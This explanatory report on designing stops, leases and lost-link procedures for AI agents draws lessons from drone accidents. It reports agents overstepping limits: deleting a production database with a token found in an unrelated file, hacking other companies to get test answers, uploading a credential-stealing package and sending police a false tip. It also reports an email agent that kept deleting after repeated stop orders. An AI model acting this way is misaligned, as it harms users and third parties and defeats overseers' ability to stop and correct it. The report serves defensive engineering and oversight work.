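| Logs | The receiving system stops confirming them | The network is slow | Store entries locally; block irreversible actions |

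The regular signal is called a *heartbeat*, a short message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. Without it, an empty log could mean that the agent is idle or that the log has stopped arriving. If the program sends "no actions in the last ten seconds" every ten seconds, a missing message indicates a fault. Numbering the log entries also exposes gaps.

Heartbeats need to go both ways, because reports may get through when instructions do not. In the simplest check, each side sends a number and the other sends it back.

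An agent should respond differently to a silent approver than to a broken channel. If the channel works but the approver hasn't answered, the agent can carry on with actions that never needed approval, because the approver could have objected to them and did not. If the channel is broken, the approver may have sent an order to stop that never arrived, so the agent can't infer anything from the lack of an objection.

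### When silence counts as approval

Some products treat an unanswered request for approval as a yes. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes agents for industrial systems. These agents act without asking for approval by default, but a customer can put an action in a "supervised" lane, where the agent asks a person and waits. By default, if nobody answers within five minutes, the agent acts "as if a person approved it".

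HiveMQ recommends this lane for reversible actions, where the default is defensible. It provides a "controlled" lane for high-impact actions such as deleting records, and advises customers to have those requests rejected if nobody answers in time.

HiveMQ's advice on unstaffed hours is more questionable. It says a customer can alert someone on call, run the agent only when staff are present, or set a short time limit after which the agent goes ahead without approval. HiveMQ restricts the last option to actions for which this is acceptable. Even so, unlike the other two, that option gives the agent more freedom at night than during the day, when somebody could correct a mistake.

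Rejecting a request when nobody replies is not always safe either. In HiveMQ's sample configuration, an agent asks permission to stop a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the program rejects the request and the line keeps running, possibly letting faulty goods through. The factory may prefer this, since a false alarm would be expensive, but someone should decide it knowingly, because the word "reject" makes the setting look more cautious than it is.

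*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. It warns against leaving an agent stalled indefinitely. The safe default depends on the job, and identifying it is the difficult part.

### Leases

A lease is permission to act that expires unless someone or something renews it. It therefore runs out even when contact is lost and a stop command can't reach the agent.

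Suppose the agent's access to a database lasts 60 seconds and a supervising program renews it every 15 seconds. The agent can miss two renewals in a row and keep working. If contact fails completely, the agent loses access between 45 and 60 seconds later, depending on when the last renewal arrived.

The database should check the lease against its own clock each time the agent makes a request. If stopping were left to the model, the lease would be just another instruction. Requests also need to be small, because a bulk deletion that starts one second before the lease expires may run for another hour.

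If a forgotten server renews an agent's lease automatically, the agent can run for months with nobody watching. The supervising program should therefore renew the lease only if the monitor is running, the logs are arriving and an approver is on duty. It can prompt the approver to confirm their presence every hour, although people may start confirming out of habit.

The supervising program also becomes a shared point of failure. If it crashes, every agent in the company may stop within the same minute. That is a good reason to test what happens to their unfinished work and to avoid making leases shorter than the job requires.

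### Setting the timer

The number of irreversible actions an agent may take before it reacts to lost contact is, on average,

N = r × p × T

where r is the number of tool calls per minute, p the share of them that are irreversible and T the time limit in minutes. With 30 calls a minute, 2% of them irreversible, a ten-minute limit allows 6 irreversible actions and a one-minute limit allows 0.6. The chance of at least one is still about 45% in the single minute, if each call is equally likely to be irreversible.

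To decide which actions to count, HiveMQ usefully suggests asking whether anything outside the system will act on the result before someone can undo it. For example, a changed delivery address is easy to correct until the van leaves.

A shorter limit causes more false stops. Suppose contact drops 22 times a month. Twenty outages last three minutes each, two last more than ten minutes, and each stop costs $10 in staff time.

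| | One-minute limit | Ten-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per month | 22 | 2 |
| Cost of the stops | $220 | $20 |
| Irreversible actions while out of contact | About 13 | 48 |

The shorter limit costs $200 more and prevents about 35 unsupervised actions, or just under $6 for each. If supervision would have caught a mistake in one of every 100 such actions, the shorter limit is worth having when the average mistake costs more than about $575. It probably isn't worth it for an agent that sends routine reminders, but it almost certainly is for one that deletes customer records.

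The company can do better by using both limits, so that the program blocks irreversible actions after one minute and stops everything else after ten. This allows the same 13 irreversible actions as the one-minute limit but causes only two full stops a month. The 20 short outages delay only the 2% of calls that are irreversible, plus any work that depends on them. The advantage disappears if the agent can't do anything useful until a blocked action goes through.

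### An agent halfway through moving customer records

A company is moving 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in 40 batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent does the following:

1. It locks the old records so that nobody can change them.
2. It copies them to the new database.
3. It compares the copies with the originals.
4. It switches the customers to the new records and removes the lock.
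5. It asks the approver for permission, then deletes the old records.

At midnight, a separate billing program will read both databases and charge every customer it finds. The approver's connection drops at 6 p.m., when the agent has finished 19 batches and copied 600 records from the twentieth. The second approver does not answer.

**Holding** means the agent stops where it is, which is fine for a few minutes but not overnight. The agent deletes nothing, but 1,000 customers can't change an address or cancel an order. At midnight the billing program will charge 600 of them twice because they are in both databases.

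The agent can return to the end of batch 19 by discarding the 600 copies and unlocking the originals. This loses no data, because nobody could change the originals while they were locked. The agent cannot return to the beginning, because it has deleted the old records for 19 batches and those customers have been using their new ones.

**Continue.** The agent finishes the job, deleting another 21,000 old records without approval. If the copies have a fault that the comparison misses, the company may have no originals left to restore.

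To **land**, the agent takes batch 20 through step 4, then marks the old records inactive instead of deleting them, so the billing program skips them. This leaves the databases in order, but the agent has to switch 1,000 customers while nobody is watching.

If the company **terminates** the agent, it cancels the agent's access and ends the program. The locks and the 600 duplicates stay in place, so this does the same harm as holding, and a person has to clear it up. Terminating is the right choice if the agent itself seems to be at fault. For example, if it has been changing records outside the batch, that would be a bigger problem than the locked accounts.

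Returning to the end of batch 19 is the best choice here, because it changes the least and leaves every customer with a working record. But if the approver disappears a few minutes later, after step 4, customers may already have changed their new records, and discarding those records would lose the changes. The agent should then keep the new records, mark the old ones as inactive and wait.

So the right procedure changes during the job, as the lost-link height did for the border agency's pilots. The company should not rely on someone to update the procedure. The program already tracks which step it has reached, so it can select the right one itself.

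The cleanup also needs its own permissions. If all of the agent's access expires with the lease, nothing can unlock the 1,000 accounts. The Predator B at Nogales had a similar problem after it descended out of radio contact, because its software could not reopen the fuel valve by itself. A second, narrower permission should therefore outlast the lease and allow only discarding unfinished copies, removing locks and marking old records as inactive. A program with fixed steps should use this permission instead of the model, so that nobody has to trust the model's judgement while it is unsupervised.

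That program may fail, as some of the drones' automatic returns did. The company should test it on dummy records by cutting the connection during each of the five steps. On the night, the program should check that the locks and duplicates are gone and call someone well before midnight if they are not. The billing team also needs to know the plan in advance so they can leave out batch 20 if the cleanup fails.

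When the approver reconnects, the agent should wait until contact has been steady for several minutes before it resumes work, because a restored link may soon drop again. The link to the Predator that crashed in 2016 came back for only a few seconds. The agent should also cancel any requests left over from before the loss and issue new ones. Otherwise the approver might open a queue of old requests in the morning and approve a deletion that made sense the evening before but no longer does.

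## Building a stop that works when needed and only then

A lost-link procedure takes over when nobody can reach the machine, whereas a stop control lets someone who can still reach it end its activity at once if they see it misbehaving. On a drone, the stop control may be a kill switch, which cuts power, or a flight termination system, which may also release a parachute.

A stop control can fail in an emergency, or it can act when nobody wants it to. Britain has had a well-documented accident of each kind. At Goodwood in July 2019, a kill switch had no effect on the Airspeeder. In Warwickshire in March 2025, a forgotten switch shut down a working aircraft in flight.

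### A kill switch with no effect

The Airspeeder had been flying for about 65 seconds when it levelled off without a command. The pilot told a colleague standing alongside, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft then climbed for more than four minutes while the guests took cover indoors. It reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. It fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and injured no one.

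The AAIB found that the aircraft had lost its control link, probably because of radio interference or a failure on board. It carried no recorder, so the investigators could not tell which. When the link failed, the flight controller froze the throttle at its last setting and levelled the aircraft. The pilot had just begun a climbing turn, so the aircraft kept climbing.

The operator had chosen this response to give the pilot time to regain contact. It left the kill switch as the only way to bring the aircraft down before the battery died. The switch worked in four steps:

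1. The pilot's colleague typed a command on a laptop.
2. A bare circuit board, hanging from the laptop by its USB cable, sent the command by radio on a different frequency from the pilot's controls.
3. A receiver on the aircraft opened a relay, an electrically operated switch in the flight controller's power supply.
4. Without power, the flight controller sent no commands and the motors stopped.

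The relay was "normally closed", so it let power through unless the kill switch opened it. If the receiver failed, the aircraft would fly on without a working stop. The radio link was also one-way, so the aircraft could not confirm that it was still receiving, and the crew could discover that the switch had failed only by trying to use it.

The switch had passed its test before take-off, but only on the ground with the motors stopped. The day before, the crew had carried the control box around the edge of the flying area to check the radio signal. They checked only the pilot's link, with the box outside the aluminium airframe, which might have blocked some of the signal. In flight, vibration could have loosened a wire on the switch's prototype circuit board. The box had also come from another aircraft that had landed hard the previous day.

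The AAIB could not establish what disabled the switch. After the crash, investigators reattached two broken parts and it worked every time.

### An approval that depended on the switch

The UK Civil Aviation Authority knew that the aircraft had no automatic return and many parts whose failure would bring it down. So it limited the aircraft's height and speed, assuming that the crew could cut the power with a switch and the wreck would land clear of the guests. If the switch failed, those limits would not keep the aircraft inside its area.

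In its safety case, the operator rated a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", partly because the kill switch used a separate frequency. The operator did not consider there what would happen if both links failed. It also described the switch as part of the aircraft's "redundancy", but a redundant part keeps a system working when another part fails, and this switch could only make the aircraft fall.

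The regulator approved the flight from documents alone. These did not have to include wiring diagrams or photographs, which could have revealed the prototype board. An official asked for a private demonstration, but the operator had no time for one. Two officials arrived about 50 minutes before the flight and asked to watch the briefing. The operator declined, also for lack of time, and they watched the flight from the hospitality area. An inspection could also have shown that only one of the three spotters had a kill switch, although each was supposed to have one under the safety case.

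The AAIB recommended that the regulator examine any unfamiliar aircraft and watch a test flight before approving it. It also wanted operators to submit a radio survey for any safety system that depends on a radio link.

### A forgotten switch in Warwickshire

The second aircraft was an Orca, a 39 kg electric drone made by Phoenix Wings. According to the AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), its crew was flying it between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital. The main pilot controlled it from a ground station some miles away. A safety pilot at the hospital field had a second, shorter-range controller that could stop the aircraft in two ways. "Terminate" cut the motors and released a parachute. "Disarm" cut the motors without releasing the parachute, and the manufacturer meant it for use on or near the ground, for example if the aircraft did not shut down after an abnormal landing.

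Both pilots set their controls to disarm after each landing and back to arm before each take-off, coordinating by radio. Before the sixth flight, the safety pilot's switch most likely stayed at disarm. This had no effect when the aircraft took off from the farm, because it was out of range of the safety pilot's controller. About halfway to the hospital, the aircraft came into range, received the disarm signal and shut down its motors. It stalled and fell from 60 metres into a wood that was open to the public, but injured no one.

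The manufacturer had foreseen this situation. The software was supposed to ignore a disarm signal until the signal had changed from disarm to arm and back. But an update in November 2024 added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove occasional glitches from the signal, and the filter disabled this protection. The manufacturer had not retested the aircraft for this scenario before releasing the update.

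The parachute should have opened automatically once the aircraft was falling faster than 2,000 feet per minute. The aircraft reached about 3,000, but disarming it, the stop that caused the fall, had also disabled the parachute. This was in the technical manual, though without the emphasis given to the switch settings, and the operator had not understood it.

The manufacturer told the AAIB that the safety pilot was unnecessary. Operators in eight countries flew the Orca, and only this operator used a safety pilot. The manufacturer argued that the extra controller made the system more complex and allowed the two pilots' settings to stop matching. That is a fair description of what happened, and the accident could not have occurred without the second controller. But the manufacturer had supplied the faulty software, so it had a reason to emphasise the crew arrangement.

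The operator has since added a check that both controllers match, and the manufacturer has fixed the software. The manufacturer was also considering removing the ability to disarm the aircraft in flight. Removing it looks like the better remedy, because the crew could still use "terminate", which deploys a parachute.

### How an extra stop changes the risk

Suppose that a stop control fails in one emergency out of 20 and acts wrongly on one flight in 1,000. A second, identical control can be added in two ways:

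| Arrangement | Fails in an emergency | Stops a healthy flight |
|---|---|---|
| One control | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two controls, either can stop the aircraft | 1 in 400 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two controls, both must agree | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The Orca had the middle arrangement, so the manufacturer was right that another controller adds a source of false stops. But the extra controller also gives the crew another chance when the first control fails. Its value depends on how often emergencies occur and how much harm false stops and failed stops each do.

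These figures assume the two controls fail independently. The Airspeeder's kill switch and flight controller used different frequencies and batteries but were in the same box, so one hard landing could have damaged both.

### Power to stop or hold to run

The Airspeeder's switch was a *power-to-stop* design, which stops the machine only if a working signal reaches it. A *hold-to-run* design stops the machine whenever the signal is lost, as a lawnmower stops when its user lets go of the handle.

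| | Power to stop | Hold to run |
|---|---|---|
| If the stop's own link fails | The machine carries on, perhaps with no warning | The machine stops |
| Main danger | No stop in an emergency | A stop during a harmless dropout |
| Better when | Stopping suddenly is dangerous | Stopping suddenly is safe |

At Goodwood, the AAIB would have preferred a "normally open" relay, which lets power through only while the kill switch is working. A failed switch would then have dropped the aircraft, probably into the empty display area. The investigators also thought that cutting the power automatically when the pilot's link failed would have been safer. The operator had wired the relay the other way so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. That would be sensible over a crowd, but made little sense over an area the crew had to keep clear of people.

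The Orca's second controller could not have been hold-to-run. The aircraft flew out of the controller's range on every trip to the farm, so it would have lost power each time.

A grace period, like the one in an AI agent's lease, can make hold-to-run more tolerant of dropouts.

### Calculating the overrun

The crew had 2.1 seconds to cut the power and keep the Airspeeder's wreck inside the 45-metre buffer, or 0.7 seconds at the higher of their two speed limits. In that time the pilot had to notice that the aircraft was not responding and tell a colleague, who then had to type a command. They would have had to be very quick to do this in two seconds, and could not realistically have done it in 0.7.

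The aircraft also flew faster than the regulator allowed. The AAIB estimated from video that it averaged 12.9 metres per second and reached a maximum of 25. At that maximum, it would have travelled 50 metres after losing power, so even cutting the power the instant it reached the edge of the display area would not have kept it inside the buffer.

An automatic cut after one second without a signal would have worked at the permitted speed. The aircraft would have travelled 11 metres during that second and 22 while falling, and landed 12 metres before the end of the buffer.

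For an agent, the overrun is the number of tool calls between the first mistake and the last call that gets through:

overrun = calls per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes for the stop to take effect)

If the refund agent makes 30 calls a minute, its manager needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, and the stop takes 10 seconds to work, the agent will make 35 calls after the problem starts. Thirty of those happen before the manager notices. An instant stop would prevent only five calls, while an alarm that halved the time to notice would prevent 15.

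Work that other systems have already accepted adds to this. If the agent has sent the bank a batch of 200 refunds, stopping the agent does not recall them. The number of calls is also a poor measure of the harm, because one call can delete a whole database.

### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how the company lost its main database on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found credentials that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

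The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live database with a single call, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew anything was wrong until the database was gone.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane called such rules "advisory, not enforcing", which fits what happened. But Crane gave too much weight to the agent's written "confession". The command that Railway received is better evidence, because a model writes such a confession afterwards, when asked, and it may not show what led to the deletion.

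Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command and the token and adds that Railway later recovered all the data. When Crane wrote, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. In both versions, the agent could read a file containing a token with access to the whole account.

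Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted them at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API would keep them for 48 hours too, which gives a person two days to notice and reverse a deletion. The same idea can work for payments if a company holds them for an hour before sending them, although customers will wait longer for their money.

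### An inbox agent that carried on

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, repeatedly tried to stop an agent that was deleting her emails. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about it and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary omitted the instruction, as most summaries did in Wang and colleagues' email test.

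At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, so she had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

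Reports differ on the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent tried to delete emails. The agent's reply to Yue referred to hundreds of emails, but that is not a reliable count. In all the accounts, messages did not stop the agent.

### Why a message is a weak stop

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that, in the default mode, the program runs the whole batch of tool calls the model has requested before adding the user's message to the text the model reads next. If one of those calls is a command that works through an entire inbox, the message waits until that command finishes. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

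In two other modes, the message waits until the whole job ends. The screenshot does not show whether the model received Yue's messages too late or received them in time and kept going. Either way, the remedy is a stop that does not pass through the model.

OpenClaw's developers moved in that direction in their next release. Its notes list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among phrases that make the program itself abort the job (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still have gone to the model as ordinary text. People in a hurry will not remember a list of phrases, and a button is easier to find.

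A stop button may only send a request. In the workplace chat service Slack, pressing stop sends a notice to the agent's developer, whose program must then end the work. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the session's status does not change until that program updates it. If the developer has not signed up for the notices, the user sees a loading symbol with no stop button.

An agent's tools can also ignore a stop. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool should stop when it receives a cancellation, but it may ignore one for a request that cannot be cancelled. Cancellation remains optional in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026). In the protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language, cancellation is "cooperative", meaning that it does not end a tool's code by force.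 A long-running tool therefore has to keep checking whether someone has cancelled the request.

### Message, process or credentials

| Way to stop the agent | What it needs | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | The model must receive it and obey | The current batch of calls, and anything the model starts next |
| Cancellation sent to a tool | The tool's code must check for it | The operation, if the tool ignores the request |
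| Halting the agent's process | Someone must reach the right machine | Work that other systems have accepted, and agents running elsewhere |
| Removing credentials | The other systems must check them at every request | Accepted work, and access through other credentials |

Removing the agent's credentials is usually the best first step, because the payment system then refuses new requests even if the manager cannot find the agent's process or has missed a copy of it. This also works if the model ignores instructions or acts to avoid being stopped. The manager should then halt the process, because an agent that loses one credential may look for another. At PocketOS, cancelling the credentials issued for the agent's job would not have blocked the token it found in an unrelated file. A company therefore needs a list of every credential its agent can reach.

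Ending an agent's process may not stop its job for good. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) made some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is helpful after a power cut, but someone who ends the process in an emergency and later restarts the computer could set the same job going again. The program needs to record that a person stopped the job and require a person to restart it.

Disarming the Orca also disabled its parachute, and revoking all of an agent's credentials can cause similar harm. The emergency stop should therefore revoke the agent's credentials but leave the narrow cleanup permission described earlier, so that locked customer accounts can still be unlocked.

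### Queued work and sub-agents

An agent often has more jobs queued, so if a stop ends only the current job, the next may start a moment later. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a stop that cancels the queued jobs before the active one, so that a waiting job cannot start while the program is shutting down.

Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to share the work. Suppose the refund agent has started five, and each of the six makes 30 calls a minute. With the same 70-second delay, the overrun is 210 calls. If the stop reaches only the original agent and the manager takes another two minutes to notice, the sub-agents make 300 more.

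Different stop commands end different parts of an agent's work. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels the sub-agents. A different abort command, which other programs can send, leaves the sub-agents running unless it specifies a job. Some commands that an agent has deliberately started in the background keep running even after a stop that cancels its sub-agents. In Anthropic's Claude Code, one key combination cancels the current work and another ends background sub-agents.

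On the developer platform of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, stopping an agent also stops the sub-agents at every level below it. But a stopped sub-agent starts again the next time something calls it, so whatever makes those calls has to stop too.

The manager needs to know when a stop reaches only part of the work. OpenClaw's "/stop" reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. For the refund agent, the screen should show "Stopping: 2 of 6 still active" until the payment system confirms that no more requests are getting through.

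### Preventing false stops

An agent's stop can also trigger by mistake. Suppose an engineer tests the refund agent's stop on Monday by setting a shared "halt" flag, then forgets to clear it. On Tuesday an agent with a cached copy of the settings starts moving customer records. An hour later it refreshes the settings, finds the flag and halts with 1,000 accounts locked. Like the Orca, it acted on a leftover setting as soon as it encountered it.

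Each stop order should name the job it applies to, so that an agent working on Tuesday's job obeys any order for that job, whenever it arrives, and ignores one left over from Monday's. Ignoring every order the agent finds on reconnecting would be dangerous, because the manager may have sent one while contact was down. If a stop flag covers all jobs, the program should check the flag's current value before starting and not start if it is set.

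A confirmation step helps prevent accidental stops, and a short one adds little delay. In Claude Code, users must press the shortcut for ending background sub-agents twice within three seconds. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make at most one or two more in that time, compared with 30 if the stop had to wait a minute for a second manager to agree.

The manager could also have two controls. "Pause" would block new payments immediately, need no confirmation and be easy to reverse. "End job" would cancel the remaining work and require a second press. Most false alarms would then cause a few minutes' delay, so staff could press "Pause" when they only suspected a problem. Pausing is riskier while the program is moving records, so it should finish or undo the current batch before it stops.

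### Rehearsing the stop

The Airspeeder's crew tested their switch under easier conditions than it would face in the air. Yue's trials had a similar weakness, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A rehearsal for the refund agent should use dummy accounts but a full-sized workload, and someone should press the stop at awkward moments:

| Situation when the manager presses stop | Required result in the payment system's records |
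|---|---|
| One payment is in progress | That payment finishes and no other begins |
| The agent's queue holds 200 refunds | None of the 200 goes out |
| Five sub-agents are working | Payments from all of them stop within the time limit |
| The model is summarising its conversation | No payment follows the summary |
| The stop command cannot reach the agent | The lease expires and payments stop |
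| The program restarts afterwards | The job stays stopped |

The company should measure the delay between pressing the stop and the last payment that gets through. If the refund agent's stop takes 25 seconds instead of the expected 10, the overrun rises from 35 calls to about 42. The test should also confirm that the cleanup program still works, so that stopping payments doesn't leave customers locked out.

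As with lost-link procedures, a few successful tests are weak evidence that a stop works. A stop that fails one time in 20 has to be tested 59 times before its chance of passing every test drops below 5%. That many tests would be impractical if each one crashed an aircraft, but a company can automate tests of an AI agent's stop on dummy accounts and run them overnight. The tests need to cover different situations, since 59 repeats of the Airspeeder's ground test would probably all have succeeded.

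Between rehearsals, a two-way heartbeat sent along the same path as the stop can show the manager whether the stop would reach the agent. At Goodwood, such a two-way link could have shown the crew that the switch wasn't working before they needed to use it.

The company should repeat the rehearsal after any update to the model, the surrounding program, the tools or the payment system, even if the update seems unrelated to the stop. The Orca's filter was meant to clean up a radio signal, and OpenClaw's automatic resumption was meant to save interrupted work. Testing a fixed list of situations before every release would catch many of these side effects. The Orca's manufacturer already knew about the forgotten switch but tested that situation only after the crash, and the test revealed the fault.

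## Raising the alarm and investigating afterwards

A stop control works only after somebody decides to use it. On 16 November 2013, a target drone was approaching the US Navy cruiser USS Chancellorsville when the operator of the ship's anti-missile gun received an alert recommending that the ship fire at it. Nobody gave the order, and the drone hit the ship.

### The drone that struck USS Chancellorsville

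The cruiser was off Point Mugu, California, to test new software for Aegis, its radar and combat system. A control team on shore flew drones at the ship as if they were missiles so the crew could practise tracking them. The team then turned the drones away. The drones were bright orange, about 13 feet (4 metres) long, and could reach 515 knots.

USNI News dates the Navy's command investigation to 28 March 2014. The extracts in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019) and the findings reported in NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* give this sequence:

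1. The drone control system failed or behaved abnormally several times that day. The shore team launched anyway and did not tell the ship.
2. The team ordered the drone to turn away, but it kept flying towards the ship.
3. The gun's operator received the "recommend fire" alert and called it out in the ship's combat centre, but did not repeat it over the internal communications net.
4. The air warfare coordinator, one of three people who could authorise firing, heard the call and did not act on it.
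5. The drone hit the ship at 13:14:00.
6. The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" at 13:14:17.

The drone made a three-foot hole and set fire to a computer room, and two sailors suffered minor burns. According to Navy Times (2015), the crew had the fire out by 13:27, and the damage came to more than $30 million.

At its top speed the drone would cover 2.4 nautical miles in 17 seconds. To give the crew even ten seconds' warning, the test conductor would have had to call 27 seconds earlier, with the drone still about 1.4 miles away.

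The investigators found that someone had configured the control system incorrectly, which filled its network with messages and made it unstable. That may explain why the drone did not turn, but not why the people watching it took so long to react. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed "false confidence in the system". Almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, although a target drone had hit the frigate Antrim in 1983 and killed a civilian.

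### Why people are slow to declare an emergency

The crew had learned to discount what the radar showed. When tracking software loses a target, it usually keeps drawing the target where it would be if it had held its course, which radar operators call "coasting". In earlier runs, drones had turned away while their tracks kept approaching the ship. So when this drone really was approaching, the screen looked much as it did after a successful turn.

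Navy Matters suggests instead showing a lost target as a growing circle of possible positions, which the crew could not mistake for a measurement. The crew also needed a procedure for checking the turn, but the exercise script had none, and it had no steps for firing at a drone.

Divided authority slowed the response further. The person who saw the alert could not order the gun to fire. Three others could, but each might have expected another to do it. Either the ship or the range could have called "rogue drone", so each could wait for the other.

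Firing also seemed risky, because many sailors believed that hitting one of these drones within 2 nautical miles would spray the ship with fragments. At top speed, a drone covers that distance in 14 seconds. A crew that waited to be certain would therefore become certain at about the time they thought it was too late to fire safely. The investigators recommended finding out how large the risk from fragments was, which someone could have done before the exercise.

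Firing too readily can be worse. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter returning to its carrier and narrowly missed a second. Air Force Times (2025) reported that Link 16, the network friendly forces use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working.

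The two crews made opposite mistakes, but both did so because they trusted equipment that had already failed that day. Both needed to know about the faults, and telling crews to be bolder would have helped only the first.

### A phrase, a trigger and permission to call

Armed forces and airlines speed up the decision to raise an alarm by agreeing on fixed phrases in advance. With a phrase such as "Mayday", nobody has to compose or interpret an explanation. Any participant in a US military flying exercise, whatever their rank, can end it by calling "knock it off". The Navy's word for possible friendly fire is "Bittersweet". These phrases save time only after someone has recognised the problem. Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos* that by the time commanders saw the danger to the fighter in 2024, it was too late for the call to help.

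A fixed trigger helps a crew recognize a rogue drone without having to judge how likely a collision is. Suppose the drone's turning point had been 5 nautical miles from the ship, and the rule had been to call "rogue drone" if the distance was still shrinking five seconds after the order to turn. At top speed, the drone would have been 4.3 nautical miles away by then. The crew would have had 30 seconds before impact, and 16 seconds before the drone came within 2 nautical miles.

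The call should lead first to something reversible, or people will hesitate to make it. Calling "knock it off" means losing a training flight, whereas firing at the wrong aircraft can kill its pilot. The staff who work with the refund agent could have a similar rule. If the agent refunds one order twice, or refunds more than $5,000 in an hour, anyone who notices types "agent emergency" in the team's chat, and the program pauses all payments. The rule should not reserve the phrase for engineers, because customers phone about odd refunds and a customer service clerk may notice the problem first.

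The manager must then accept honest false alarms as normal. At Nogales the crew never declared an emergency, even after they had lost the aircraft. If false alarms become frequent, the manager should change what triggers them, or people will start ignoring the alarms, as the cruiser's crew ignored the radar tracks.

### Shooting down a Reaper

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force decided to destroy one of its own drones, an armed MQ-9 Reaper, after operators lost control of it over northern Afghanistan and it was heading for Tajikistan. Smithsonian Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying the order came only "after exhausting all options" for regaining control.

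An F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the Reaper's engine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which cites a New York Times report on leaked military documents, the drone's controller then regained contact at the last minute and steered it into remote terrain. The U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, records that the drone hit a mountainside and that there were no reports of civilian injuries, but it does not mention the controller regaining contact.

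The Air Force might have recovered the aircraft if it had waited a little longer. But nobody could have known that at the time, and an armed drone in another country's airspace would have been a much bigger problem than a lost aircraft. The border made the decision easier by setting a deadline. The operators could keep trying gentler remedies until the aircraft came close to the border, while the fighter got into position.

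People who decide to destroy a runaway drone can't always do it. In August 1956, American interceptors fired rockets at one over southern California and failed to bring it down.

The equivalent for an agent might be to disconnect an entire server, even if this also takes the company's website offline. A company can decide in advance when to do this. For example, if an agent is intruding on another organisation's systems and cancelling the agent's credentials has not stopped it within five minutes, the engineer on duty disconnects the server without asking anyone. The engineer should not erase the server, because investigators will need its data.

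### Who acts as air traffic control on a network

When a drone strays, air traffic controllers can warn other pilots and phone the drone's operator, no matter who owns it. The internet has no equivalent of air traffic control. When AI agents strayed into other people's systems in 2026, it was mostly up to the owners of those systems to notice.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, to find the answers to a test. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI models of its own. Few of the organisations an agent might reach are as well prepared.

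Automatic defences can stop a harmful action without identifying who took it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Virtualization Review (2026) describes how a security company's scanner installed the package, which then sent the company's credentials back to the model. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, but only after the credentials had been sent. The removal protected later users but did not lead Anthropic to the problem, which it found months later by reading its own transcripts.

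The transponder would be an easy part of air traffic control to copy. It identifies an aircraft to anyone who can receive its signal, and an agent's requests could similarly carry a code that identifies the company running it and an emergency contact. The network equipment through which the agent connects should attach the code, since an agent trying to get past a restriction might leave it out. The victim of a break-in would then know whom to call and could reach someone with the power to stop the agent, although the code would not prevent the break-in itself.

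### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for submitting information about the case.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it might have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. The site gave no description. The model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

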